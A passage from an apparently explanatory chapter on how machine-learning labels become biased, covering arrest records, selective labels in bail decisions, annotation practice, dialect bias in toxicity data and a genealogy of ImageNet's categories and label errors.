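A model trained on arrests learns to predict the chance that someone offends multiplied by the chance that police catch them. If police caught the same fraction of offenders everywhere, the scores would be too low but would still rank people correctly. When that fraction varies, a high score can reflect either a higher chance of offending or a higher chance of being caught.

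The best-known dispute about these scores mostly left this problem aside. For *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years, the benchmark the tool's makers used. Among people without new charges, the tool had rated Black defendants as high risk at almost twice the rate of White defendants. The company disputed the analysis, and other critics replied that the scores were calibrated. Later work proved that calibration and equal error rates generally cannot both hold when the groups reoffend at different rates. Both sides tested the scores against police and court records, so neither result shows how well COMPAS predicted crime.

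Some researchers consider arrests for violent crime a safer proxy, because police have less discretion over whether to make them. They also point out that the racial mix of offenders described by victims roughly matches that of people arrested. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this view on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Every incident involved one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White.

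Police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a White offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The difference was large for robbery (36% against 19%) and small for murder (73% against 67%) and rape (27% against 25%). Much of the overall difference came from where the incidents happened. In Memphis, where 89% of the offenders in simple assaults were Black, 26% of those assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, where 57% were Black, 54% did. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates.

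Suppose a person in Memphis and a person in Nashville each have a 40% chance of committing an assault that police hear about. Such assaults lead to arrest 26% of the time in Memphis and 54% of the time in Nashville, so their chances of arrest are about 10% (0.4 × 0.26) and 22% (0.4 × 0.54). A model trained to predict arrests, with city as an input, will rate the person in Nashville as about twice as dangerous.

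For violent crime, the arrest label may understate the risk from Black offenders relative to White offenders. For drug and traffic offences, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, which would bias the scores in the opposite direction. No single correction for race can fix both biases. Because the arrest rate for rape is low, a tool trained on arrests may also badly underestimate the risk from sex offenders. These figures leave out unreported crimes and cannot identify wrongful arrests. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that correcting the arrest label requires other sources of data.

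Location creates a further difficulty because it affects both past and future arrests. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compare two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, since it takes fewer to build up the same record there. A model that includes the neighbourhood will correctly predict more future arrests for that person, but may wrongly imply that they will commit more crime than the other. The researchers used 25,918 real felony arrest cases but had to simulate who reoffended. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions of crime under some assumptions and worsened them under others. A developer therefore has to defend an assumption about crime before deciding whether to include the neighbourhood.

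### Outcomes observed only for some people

Labels can also be missing because of someone's earlier decision. Researchers call this problem selective labels, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. A defendant who gets bail may come to trial, fail to appear or commit another crime. If a judge detains the defendant, nobody learns what would have happened on release. A model trained on released defendants estimates E[Y | X, released], which equals E[Y | X] only if judges' decisions are unrelated to the outcome Y among defendants with the same X.

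Judges often know things that the data omits. Imagine 100 defendants with identical records. The judge releases the 60 whose families have come to court, and 6 of them miss their trial. Of the 40 whom the judge detains, 12 would have missed it. If all 100 had been released, 18% would have missed their trial, but the rate in the data is 10% because it covers only those released. If the court then uses a model trained on this data to justify releasing everyone with the same record, it will see nearly twice as many missed trials as it expected.

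*Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) analyses a similar case, in which a data scientist knows whether a person was carrying contraband only if police searched that person. If officers search one group on weaker suspicion, a smaller share of those searches will find contraband, so a model trained on the results may rate that group as lower risk. If the label were arrests instead, heavier policing of a group would tend to raise its risk scores. An auditor who knows that the police were biased therefore still needs to know how the labels were produced to tell which way the model will err.

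A standard correction gives more weight to released people who resemble those in detention. Like the remedy for the child-welfare records, it needs some outcomes for every kind of person, because reweighting cannot supply them for a group that courts never release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that it is often too much to assume such outcomes exist, and gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

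Another approach is to report a range. In the example of the 100 defendants, the true rate must lie between 6%, if none of the detained people would have missed trial, and 46%, if all of them would have. A developer who assumes that detained people are between one and three times as likely to miss trial as released people can narrow this to 10–18%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods for calculating such bounds with many characteristics at once. A range shows how much uncertainty the missing outcomes leave, but it may be too wide to decide a case.

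Experts' decisions can fill some of the gaps. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines them with observed outcomes to create labels, with calls to a child-maltreatment hotline as its real-world example. In simulations where outcomes were visible only for cases a worker had chosen to pursue, the combined labels gave the best predictions in every setting except the one designed to make the method fail. The method is vulnerable to mistakes that all the experts share, because their agreement makes those mistakes look like knowledge.

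### Changing or correcting the label

The most direct remedy is to measure something closer to the concept. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the maker of the health algorithm, the company repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the algorithm's inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

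This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity, at least as measured by chronic conditions. Combining labels also suits a programme meant to both improve health and save money. But someone has to choose how much weight to give health and cost, and the cost part still has the original problem. The health part depends on diagnoses, which patients with poor access to doctors are less likely to receive.

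*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes. Blood tests reveal further cases that doctors have missed. The model used race and ethnicity as well as age and body mass index, but its scores were still wrong for each group when compared with a measure that also counted the cases found by blood tests. Including a patient's group in a model's inputs can improve its predictions of diagnoses in that group, but it doesn't help the model predict the cases that doctors missed.

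If a better label is unavailable, developers can try to model the proxy's errors. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) does this for diabetes by correcting diagnoses for poor access to care. The corrected model predicted true diabetes better than ordinary models, which underestimated the risk whether they used few or many features. Removing features was not enough because diabetes was underdiagnosed in every group.

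The correction depends on knowing the size of the error. In the invented cost example, analysts who know that group B generates 75% of the expected cost can divide its costs by 0.75 and recover each person's need exactly. If they believe the figure is 90%, the effective cut-off for B will be a need of 72, and they will admit 28% of the group, compared with 20% without a correction and 40% of A. A small sample with accurate labels could supply the missing figure, much as the maths-tutoring team used a few schools' reading scores to check its substitute.

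### Rubric embeddings

Another remedy is to keep the biased label but restrict the information a model can use to reproduce it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct and created biased labels by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting the same average from women's, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5.

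Models that process essays and reference letters usually first convert each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that captures patterns in the language but whose individual values have no clear meaning. Isley and colleagues replaced the embeddings with a rubric of 396 items that admissions staff considered important, such as coursework, work experience and the strength of references. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored every application on the items. The rubric is a kind of systematized concept, since it sets out what counts as a good applicant, but it determines the model's inputs and leaves the labels unchanged.

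To measure bias, the researchers made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar clues, and compared the predictions for the two. They proved that a model which perfectly predicts the biased label has a bias of

baseline bias + 2b × (average change in the predicted probability of being male)

The baseline is the bias that would remain with correct labels. The last term depends on how clearly the inputs reveal gender. For ordinary embeddings the change was 0.91 and the baseline was −0.64, a slight bias against men. With b = 2.5, the formula gives about 3.9 points in men's favour. When the researchers simulated admitting the top 20% at that level of bias, almost no women got in.

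A model could still identify gender from applications edited to remove the obvious clues. It scored 0.81 on an accuracy measure where guessing scores 0.5, compared with 0.996 for the original applications and 0.62 for the rubric. Models trained on the rubric showed almost no bias between the two versions of an application. At every level of bias, they also admitted the classes with the highest true scores and the most even balance of men and women. They predicted the true scores more accurately than the other models but the biased labels less accurately, as we would expect from the theorem about extra features.

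Other methods did worse. Removing everything correlated with gender pushed the model towards admitting men and women in proportion to their applications, regardless of relevant differences between the two groups. Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions eliminated the measured bias but admitted fewer women than the rubric did. It corrected for the slight baseline bias against men, which came from gaps in the embeddings rather than the officers' scores.

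These results depend on favourable assumptions. The formula requires that the bias depend only on a person's group. Costs in the invented health example don't meet this requirement, because the shortfall for group B is $250 at a need of 10 and $2,250 at a need of 90. The explanation for the rubric's accuracy also requires that the rubric contain nearly everything the officers considered. It likely did, since the researchers built it with admissions staff at the same programme whose scores they used as the truth. If the staff's idea of merit was too narrow, the test could not show it. The rubric did well on applicants' earlier grades and test scores but did not always come first.

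The rubric also gives little protection when the labels are biased for or against something it includes. In another simulation, Isley and colleagues biased the labels towards applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric model still treated the male and female versions of an application alike, and it admitted a more balanced class than a model using ordinary embeddings did. But it learned to overvalue those degrees, and the quality of the class fell as the bias grew. A health model restricted to a list of illnesses could fail in the same way. If hospitals spend too little on an illness that is more common among Black patients, a model trained on cost will give that illness too little weight.

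## How do human judgements become labels?

When no existing record is close enough to their concept, developers can ask people to judge each item. These people could apply the concept itself, but in practice they work with items, instructions and answer options that someone else chose.

Harvey and colleagues mapped these choices in four stages: designing the task, managing annotators and collecting their answers, assessing quality, and improving or settling the labels. They learned the usual order of the work from 132 publications, dated 1972 to 2026, but found few accounts there of how teams make each decision. They filled this gap with ten interviews, nine of them with people who had both managed projects and annotated data. All ten interviewees held research posts, so the map reflects the experience of people who design annotation more than that of people who annotate for a living.

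### Choosing the items and the unit

A team first chooses and prepares the items to be labelled. One participant wanted crowdworkers to judge how clear websites' terms of service were. He could strip the formatting code from each page, which would also remove bold type and font sizes, or leave it in, which would make the text harder to read. If a company prints its cancellation fee in large bold letters, annotators who see the stripped page can judge only the wording.

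The team must also decide how much material gets one label. The researchers who labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes chose longer passages because annotators agreed on them more often. The length of the passage can also change which trial seems to contain more stereotyping. If a lawyer in trial A says five times in one exchange that a woman wanted sex, and lawyers in trial B say it twice, in separate exchanges, annotators who label sentences will count five claims in A and two in B. Annotators who label exchanges will count one in A and two in B. Both sets of counts could be correct. Sentences are the better unit for studying how often jurors hear a claim, while exchanges may suit a study of how often lawyers raise the subject.

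### Who decides the possible answers?

Annotators can give only the answers that the form allows. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied who decides which answers are allowed. They did several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that label images for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers.

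One of the Sofia company's clients, which was building a facial-recognition model for mobile phones, emailed a short set of instructions. Annotators had to draw a box around each face and choose a sex (male or female), an age group and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican". The list had no entry for people from the Middle East, although nearly all the company's annotators came from there. Two of the age groups overlapped, so a 16-year-old fitted both. Yet the annotator who managed the project called the work easy and said nobody had asked him about it. When the company's staff were unsure of a label, they deferred to the client.

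In Buenos Aires, a potential client let the annotators devise their own categories for vehicles entering a petrol station. They started with five and added others, such as pick-ups and SUVs, as they counted. They worried about what the client expected, and a quality analyst said the team tried to guess what the client would value most. A reviewer recalled being sure of her labels on an earlier project until the client rejected them, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along. Staff at both companies defined quality in much the same way, as doing what the client expects.

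Miceli and colleagues argue that research on biased labels has concentrated on annotators' prejudices and neglected the power of clients and managers. Their fieldwork is good evidence of who settles questions about meaning, but it cannot show how many labels would have been different if annotators had more say, and the researchers deliberately chose companies with clear hierarchies. They accept that standardization can be useful. Annotators found clear instructions easier to work with, and an insurer that wants software to assess damaged cars needs annotators to grade scratches the same way.

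*Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to relations between countries. Companies in rich Western countries write many of the categories, and workers in poorer countries apply them, often to people from societies they do not know. One such category is "Afroamerican", although a photograph of a Black person does not show whether that person is American. The paper offers a theory based on other people's research and does not test how such labels differ from those that local annotators would give.

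Pay gives workers a further reason not to object. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation, selected from 30,897 records from seven academic venues between 2020 and 2025. It reports that workers who fear losing payment suppress their own reading of an item and guess what the requester (the person who posted the task) wants. If several workers guess alike, their agreement is evidence of what the requester expects, but only weak evidence about the item.

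### One reading or many?

Guidelines can tell every annotator to apply the same reading of a concept, or they can ask for each annotator's own reading. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the first kind prescriptive and the second descriptive in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*.

They compared the two by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to 60 annotators, randomly divided into three groups of 20.

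| What the group received | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| The question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines on what counts as hate speech | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions. The two groups also tended to disagree about the same posts, which suggests that people given only a definition fall back on their own views. The experiment suggests that the newspaper's editors could have kept the word "demeans" in their guidelines by adding explanations and examples. The score of 0.78 is evidence that the labels are reliable, but it doesn't show that they are valid.

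Prescriptive guidelines make the chosen interpretation public, so outsiders can challenge it. They also make disagreement between annotators useful, because it points to a careless annotator or a gap in the rules. But whoever chooses the interpretation may ignore minority views. The rules can also become very long. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of them, according to a 2021 leak.

A descriptive project is more like an opinion survey and needs the kind of sample a survey would use. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a study of how people judge toxic language, had 641 people rate 15 posts, whereas most datasets have only a few annotators per item. Unusual opinions are also hard to tell from mistakes, since no answer is officially wrong.

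Röttger and colleagues do not prefer either approach, but they object to projects that never choose one, because the resulting labels neither represent a range of opinion nor apply a consistent policy. The newspaper needs prescriptive labels to enforce house rules. If the editors want to know which comments drive readers like Maria away, they should ask those readers and keep each reader's answer separate.

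Even a project with detailed rules usually records each label without the rule used to choose it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item. If the newspaper's form had required this, the editors could have seen which rule Ana thought the remark about recipes had broken, and that Tom thought it had broken none.

### Recruiting and training annotators

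All ten of Harvey's participants had trouble deciding whom to hire. They regarded experts as the best annotators but often could not afford them. Requesters on crowdwork platforms rarely meet their workers, so they need another way to judge them. In *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) drew on interviews with 52 requesters and found that they relied on entry requirements and trial tasks, some reasonable and some arbitrary. Rothschild and colleagues argue that these checks are also measurements, and that they fall short on reliability and validity.

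A trial task can also hide a disagreement about the concept. Suppose the newspaper tests applicants on comments it has already labelled, including the reply to Maria, which it labelled 0. An applicant who recognizes the insult is marked wrong. If the editors hire only people with perfect scores, agreement will rise because they have turned away everyone who reads the comment as Ana does.

Knowing a community can matter more than passing a general test of skill. Munir and colleagues describe a study of tweets from vulnerable groups in Chicago, in which students consistently saw less aggression than community members, who flagged more posts because they wanted to protect their neighbours. Research on African American English shows that outsiders can also err by labelling too strictly, so a team cannot correct for their unfamiliarity by making every label stricter or more lenient.

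Annotators' judgements also change as they work. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues where someone tries to influence a teenager. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again. The total number of technique labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average annotators kept only 65% of their original choices for each technique. They kept about 75% of their "flattery" labels but only 41% of their labels for the vaguer category "liking", which they often replaced with a more specific label.

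The researchers interpret much of this as growing skill, especially among the psychologists and communication experts. They report that a language model did slightly better when they gave it 30 examples with later labels than with earlier ones (0.536 against 0.521, where 1 is a perfect match). This is weak evidence, because the test labels came from the same annotators' work on the other dialogues. The later labels may match them better simply because the annotators had settled into habits. A question-and-answer session after the first 30 dialogues could also explain some of the changes. An auditor can look for such shifts only if the dataset shows when annotators assigned each label.

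### Finding the source of a bad label

Besides looking through samples and measuring agreement, some of Harvey's participants compared their labels with "gold" labels, which are reference answers that often come from experts. Two participants warned that gold labels miss problems if they cover an unrepresentative set of items. None of these checks alone shows why a label is wrong. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of problems, illustrated here with examples from the newspaper.

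| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the annotator did not follow the instructions | Tom is tired and overlooks a slur on the list | Give feedback, retrain or remove the annotator |
| Ambiguity: the instructions leave the answer open | The guidelines do not say whether sarcasm can be an insult | Rewrite the guidelines or change the answer options |
| Impossibility: the item contains too little information | "You again?" could come from a friend or from the man who follows Maria | Show the surrounding thread or remove the item |
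| Subjectivity: the answer depends on personal values | Ana and Tom understand a joke in the same way but disagree about whether it is insulting | State which view to apply, or change the answer options |
| Identity: the annotator is not from the intended group | The editors want to know what women find insulting, but Tom answers | Select annotators from that group |

Retraining Tom will help if he overlooked a slur, but not if he needs to know who wrote "You again?" When the judgement is subjective, the remedy also depends on what the labels are for. Clearer instructions suit a prescriptive project, while a descriptive project should record the disagreement.

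Workers can lose pay when managers misjudge why annotators disagree. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study of managers who took low agreement as a sign of annotator error, rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and refused to pay them. If the instructions were ambiguous, new annotators would disagree for the same reason.

Teams can separate some of these sources by changing the procedure. A "cannot tell" option lets annotators report that an item lacks the necessary information. The face-labelling project needed this option, because a photograph may not show a person's ethnicity or whether they are 64 or 66, but its annotators had to choose an answer. Asking the same person again later helps distinguish a slip, which will probably not recur, from a settled opinion. The influence study complicates this test, since people may also change an answer because they have learned something.

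### Combining the answers

Several of Harvey's participants thought some of their items were truly ambiguous, but their next task required one label for each. Majority voting, the usual way to choose a single label, works well when each item has a right answer that most annotators find and their mistakes are independent. When annotators differ in their values, it keeps only the most common view.

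When a majority vote decides the label, adding voters makes a minority view less likely to appear in the training data. Suppose 30% of a newspaper's readers would call a certain comment abusive. If five randomly chosen readers vote, the chance of a majority for "abusive" is about 16%. With 25 readers, it falls to about 2%. The larger panel gives a more reliable label, but it is more likely to leave out the view of almost a third of readers. The newspaper could keep that view by recording the proportion, 0.3, as the label.

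Munir and colleagues call reliance on majority votes a "consensus trap" and argue that it typically favours a Western, White and male perspective. They cite a study of a system that predicts how a "jury" with a chosen demographic make-up would judge a comment. Changing the jury's make-up changed 14% of the system's toxicity classifications.

Their review shows that many researchers have found problems with forced consensus, but it does not estimate how often a vote gives the wrong answer. It probably also represents critics of annotation better than everyday users of labels. More than half of the original records came from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but only 18 of the 346 remaining papers did, partly because the reviewers filtered that conference more strictly. Some disagreement is also error, especially when annotators are supposed to apply one set of rules, so a team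 that keeps every answer still has to look for mistakes.

### Dialect and toxicity labels

The best-known case of annotators misreading a community involves African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them. Some of its ordinary expressions look rude to outsiders. Perspective, a public tool that rates the toxicity of comments, scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6%. Replacing "him" with "his ass", which speakers of the dialect understand as harmless, raised the score to 95%.

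In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) traced this problem to the training data. They examined two widely used collections, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, and used the words in each tweet to estimate the probability that it was in the dialect. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

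A classifier trained on the smaller collection wrongly flagged 46.3% of the dialect tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in English more typical of White users. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for the dialect tweets (94.3% against 87.5%), probably because annotators had labelled most of them offensive, so a classifier that flagged nearly all of them usually matched the annotators' labels. The error rates leave out any harmless dialect tweets that annotators had wrongly labelled offensive.

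The correlation alone does not prove that annotators misjudged the tweets. The smaller collection came from searching Twitter for terms in a hate speech database, which may have brought in an unusual sample of dialect tweets. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on 1,351 tweets from both collections, with five annotators for each tweet under each set of instructions. Without extra information, annotators said that 42.5% of the dialect tweets could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when annotators were told about the dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race.

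The experiment shows that missing context changed the labels, but it doesn't show which labels were right. Three-quarters of the annotators were White, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. In Harvey's terms, the problem could be impossibility, because the original annotators saw the text without information about its author, or identity, because few of them knew the dialect. Showing annotators more context would address the first problem, and hiring speakers of the dialect would address the second.

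Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) later found the same pattern in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and all of them predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for African American English. *Annotators with Attitudes* examined annotators' beliefs as a possible cause. According to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A majority vote would therefore give different labels depending on who the annotators were.

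Developers can reduce the harm without relabelling anything. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxic language while reducing its reliance on signs of the dialect. It wrongly flagged far fewer dialect tweets, with little loss of performance. But the labels stay the same, so the next team to use them has to correct for the bias again.

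### Is a ground truth found or made?

Nobody can look up whether a tweet is truly offensive. Högberg and colleagues argue more broadly that people construct every ground truth, including those that record physical facts. In their Mars example, developers sorted the same terrain first into 14 types and then into five, and nothing about the planet settles how many types there are. Another Mars project counted a crater as "fresh" only if the researchers had one image from before the impact and another from after it. Some truly fresh craters must have failed this test because no spacecraft had photographed the site in time.

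Högberg and colleagues answer four opposing views. The first is that good datasets simply represent natural facts. They reply that different instruments, categories and labellers would have produced different labels. The second is that experts can serve as oracles or neutral sensors, but doctors disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier judgements. The third is that more data would solve the problem. More data may improve a model, they say, but someone still has to choose what to collect and how to label it. The fourth is that documenting all these choices takes too much work. They reply that it is necessary for using the labels properly.

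Their replies are convincing within their scope, but a label that people have constructed can still be wrong about the world. A well-known dataset sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and its makers put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. This rule is sensible for someone deciding which mushrooms to eat, but it may add false examples for a researcher studying what makes mushrooms poisonous, because some of those species may be safe to eat.

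The mushroom dataset also weakens the objection about work. Högberg and colleagues would like developers to build several ground truths for one problem and compare the results, which they admit is expensive. But keeping "unknown" as a third class would have taken the dataset's makers almost no extra work, and without it, later users cannot tell which "poisonous" species were only suspected of being poisonous.

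## How can an outsider reconstruct the steps behind an existing dataset?

Most datasets come with less explanation than the mushroom dataset, whose users can read the rule its makers followed. The people who built a dataset may also have changed jobs or forgotten the details. An outsider can still reconstruct many of the steps from concept to label by combining published papers, old copies of the data, interviews and the labelled items themselves.

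ImageNet is an unusually well-studied example. It contains about 14 million photographs from the web, sorted into nearly 22,000 categories. A team at Princeton and Stanford announced it in 2009 and later ran a yearly competition in recognizing objects. In 2012 a neural network won by a wide margin, which helped make neural networks the dominant approach in AI.

### A procedure for tracing a dataset

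The same seven steps suit any labelled dataset, and a later section tries them on classification systems outside machine learning.

1. Write down the claim that people make for the system, in their own words, and the use they have in mind.
2. List every version of the dataset and every source its makers drew on, with dates. Find out which version the system used.
3. Recover the definitions, annotation guidelines and code, and note which of them the annotators saw.
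4. Identify who decided each step. Include people who decided without knowing it, such as the authors of a word list that the makers borrowed.
5. Note what else the makers could have done at the time, and why they didn't.
6. Ask people who know the subject to compare a sample of items with the written definition.
7. Mark each link between the concept and the labels as documented, inferred or unknown.

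A link is documented if a record, or a check that anyone can repeat, shows what happened, and inferred if an explanation fits the evidence but others would fit too. Auditors rarely follow the steps in order, because an odd item they find in step 6 often leads them to reread the guidelines. Developers can spare outsiders much of this work by filling in documentation forms as they build the dataset, which the next section covers.

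### Genealogy and its evidence

In *Bringing the People Back In* (2020), Denton, Hanna and colleagues proposed a research programme on how datasets came about. They call it genealogy, a term they took from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it for histories of practices and ideas and of the conditions that produced them. Researchers who use a standard dataset every day tend to stop asking who chose its categories. Denton and colleagues want to recover such choices so that people can challenge them.

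Their programme addresses four questions. They analyse papers and documentation to learn how dataset makers justify their decisions. To learn how a particular dataset arose, they study its history and interview its creators and others who worked on it. They examine citations and institutional networks to explain how some datasets become standards. Finally, they propose to observe computer science laboratories, because the negotiations behind a dataset often leave no written record.

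They built on the "archaeology" of datasets in *Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2019), a search for hidden assumptions in the overall taxonomy, the individual categories and the labelled pictures. ImageNet had a category for "debtor", for example, which assumes that debt is visible in a photograph. In a genealogy, a researcher would also ask who drew up the list that contained "debtor", what the list was for, and why nobody took the word out.

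Each kind of evidence has limits.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, talks and websites | What the makers said they did, and their stated reasons | Whether they did it, and what they omitted |
| Archived versions and code | What changed, and roughly when | Why it changed |
| Interviews | Rejected options, informal rules, disagreements | Details that people have forgotten or reinterpreted |
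| Inspection of items | How well the labels fit a definition | Which step caused a bad fit |

An auditor should check interviews against older records, since people can leave out important steps, as CarCorp's analyst did.

The same group applied the method to ImageNet in *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021). They relied on fifteen texts, ten of which were written by ImageNet's creators or reported on them. None were by the annotators, mostly because such texts are hard to find.

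### Which claim, and which ImageNet?

Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, said that ImageNet would "map out the entire world of objects". On the project's website, the team described a more modest aim, saying it created the dataset to benchmark object recognition "at a time when it barely worked" (ImageNet, 2021). A dataset can be good enough to rank competing programs without being an accurate map of the world. An outsider can directly test the narrower claim behind a single label, that the picture contains the thing described in the category's definition.

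The name ImageNet refers to several datasets. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) identifies five official versions and at least four unofficial ones.

| Version | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| First announcement, 2009 | 5,247 | 3.2 million |
| Full dataset, autumn 2011 | 21,841 | 14,197,087 |
| Competition subset, 2010–2017 | 1,000 | About 1.4 million |
| Full dataset, winter 2021 | 19,167 | 13,153,500 |

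Companies also keep their own copies of ImageNet. Google's has two extra categories, "picture" and "bleacher". If a developer reports only that a model was trained on ImageNet, an auditor can't tell whether the training data had 2,832 categories of people, as in the 2011 version, or three, as in the competition subset.

### From a word to a labelled picture

ImageNet's creators took their categories from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began building in 1985. WordNet groups nouns into "synsets", sets of synonyms that share a single meaning. Each synset has a definition and a place in a hierarchy, in which a coffee table, for example, is a kind of table. The team therefore had a systematized concept for every category before it collected any pictures. *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to the linguist Christiane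 Fellbaum, who told Fei-Fei Li that her own group had given up on finding a picture for each WordNet entry.

Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), several of whom worked on the original dataset, describe the next steps in *Towards Fairer Datasets*. The original team typed the words of each synset into several image search engines, adding related terms and translations. Search engines of the time relied mostly on captions and tags, and only about 10% of the results were correct. Luccioni and Crawford point out that the creators never specified which engines they used. Later accounts mention Google and the photo-sharing site Flickr, but the full list is unknown.

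The team then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to remove the wrong pictures. Each worker saw one category, its WordNet definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of pictures, and clicked every picture that contained the thing described. The team told workers to ignore any other objects in the picture. Categories that were harder to judge needed agreement from more workers. More than 50,000 people checked over 160 million candidate pictures.

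The workers could only confirm or reject the label that the search had proposed. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes how this went wrong for the category "sunglass". WordNet defines a sunglass as a convex lens for starting fires with the sun's rays, but ImageNet's category contains pictures of sunglasses, which also have a category of their own. The workers could see the definition, so they either missed it or ignored it, but the search had probably found few such lenses for them to choose.

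ImageNet's team had considered other ways of labelling. Jia Deng, one of the creators, calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need 19 years to label the pictures. The team also thought of having an algorithm sort the pictures first, but feared that the labels would then be only as good as the algorithms of the day. PASCAL, an earlier collection with 20 categories, was labelled in-house. eBird, which dates from about the same time as ImageNet, has nearly 3 million pictures of birds collected and labelled by birdwatchers. These examples suggest that ImageNet's team could have had labels from people with more expertise for some subjects, though probably not for all 22,000 categories.

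The dataset's creators reported little about the workers. According to *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets*, they reported that workers came from 167 countries but not which countries supplied the most, what the workers earned or anything about their backgrounds. On a slide from 2010, the team asked whether crowdwork exploited "chained prisoners", and answered with figures suggesting that most workers did it for extra cash alongside a full-time job.

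*On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* also argues that the creators treated workers as interchangeable because they assumed that everyone sees the same things in a picture. It cites the use of majority rule to settle disagreements and a talk in which Li stressed that a student who described a picture after a brief glance was "not special". This is plausible, but cost and speed could explain the same choices, and there is stronger evidence for those motives.

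### Checking the animals

Wild animals are a good test of ImageNet's labels because biologists have fairly firm definitions of species. Wild animals also make up 27% of the 1,000 classes in the competition subset. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2023) recruited 20 experts to check 13,450 pictures, 50 from each of 269 classes. The pictures came from the validation set, which researchers use to test models.

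The experts judged 12.3% of the labels wrong. The share was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and in 16 classes at least half the labels were wrong. In the "centipede" class, 60% of the pictures showed something else, mostly millipedes or furry caterpillars. The experts also found 11.5% of the classes unclear and 11.9% overlapping. The competition's organizers had stated that no class would contain another, but the classes include both "mongoose" and "meerkat", which is a kind of mongoose.

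The worst class was "black-footed ferret", an endangered North American species. An expert working with Kisel and colleagues relabelled its 50 validation pictures and found that only one showed the right animal, while 80% showed domestic ferrets. The steps behind these errors start with WordNet, whose entry lists three names: "black-footed ferret", "ferret" and the Latin *Mustela nigripes*. The dataset's creators used such names as search terms, and most people who write "ferret" under a photograph mean the pet. Workers then saw a ferret under a heading that included the word "ferret", and had no way to suggest another label.

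This account fits every recorded step, but it is still an inference. Luccioni and Rolnick emphasize that few photographs of the species exist because it is rare and active at night. They also blame the inexperience of the workers and of the photographers who wrote the captions. All of these causes could have contributed. An auditor could partly separate them by searching for each name in turn and giving the results to experts and novices, although search engines have changed since the team used them.

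### Checking the corrections

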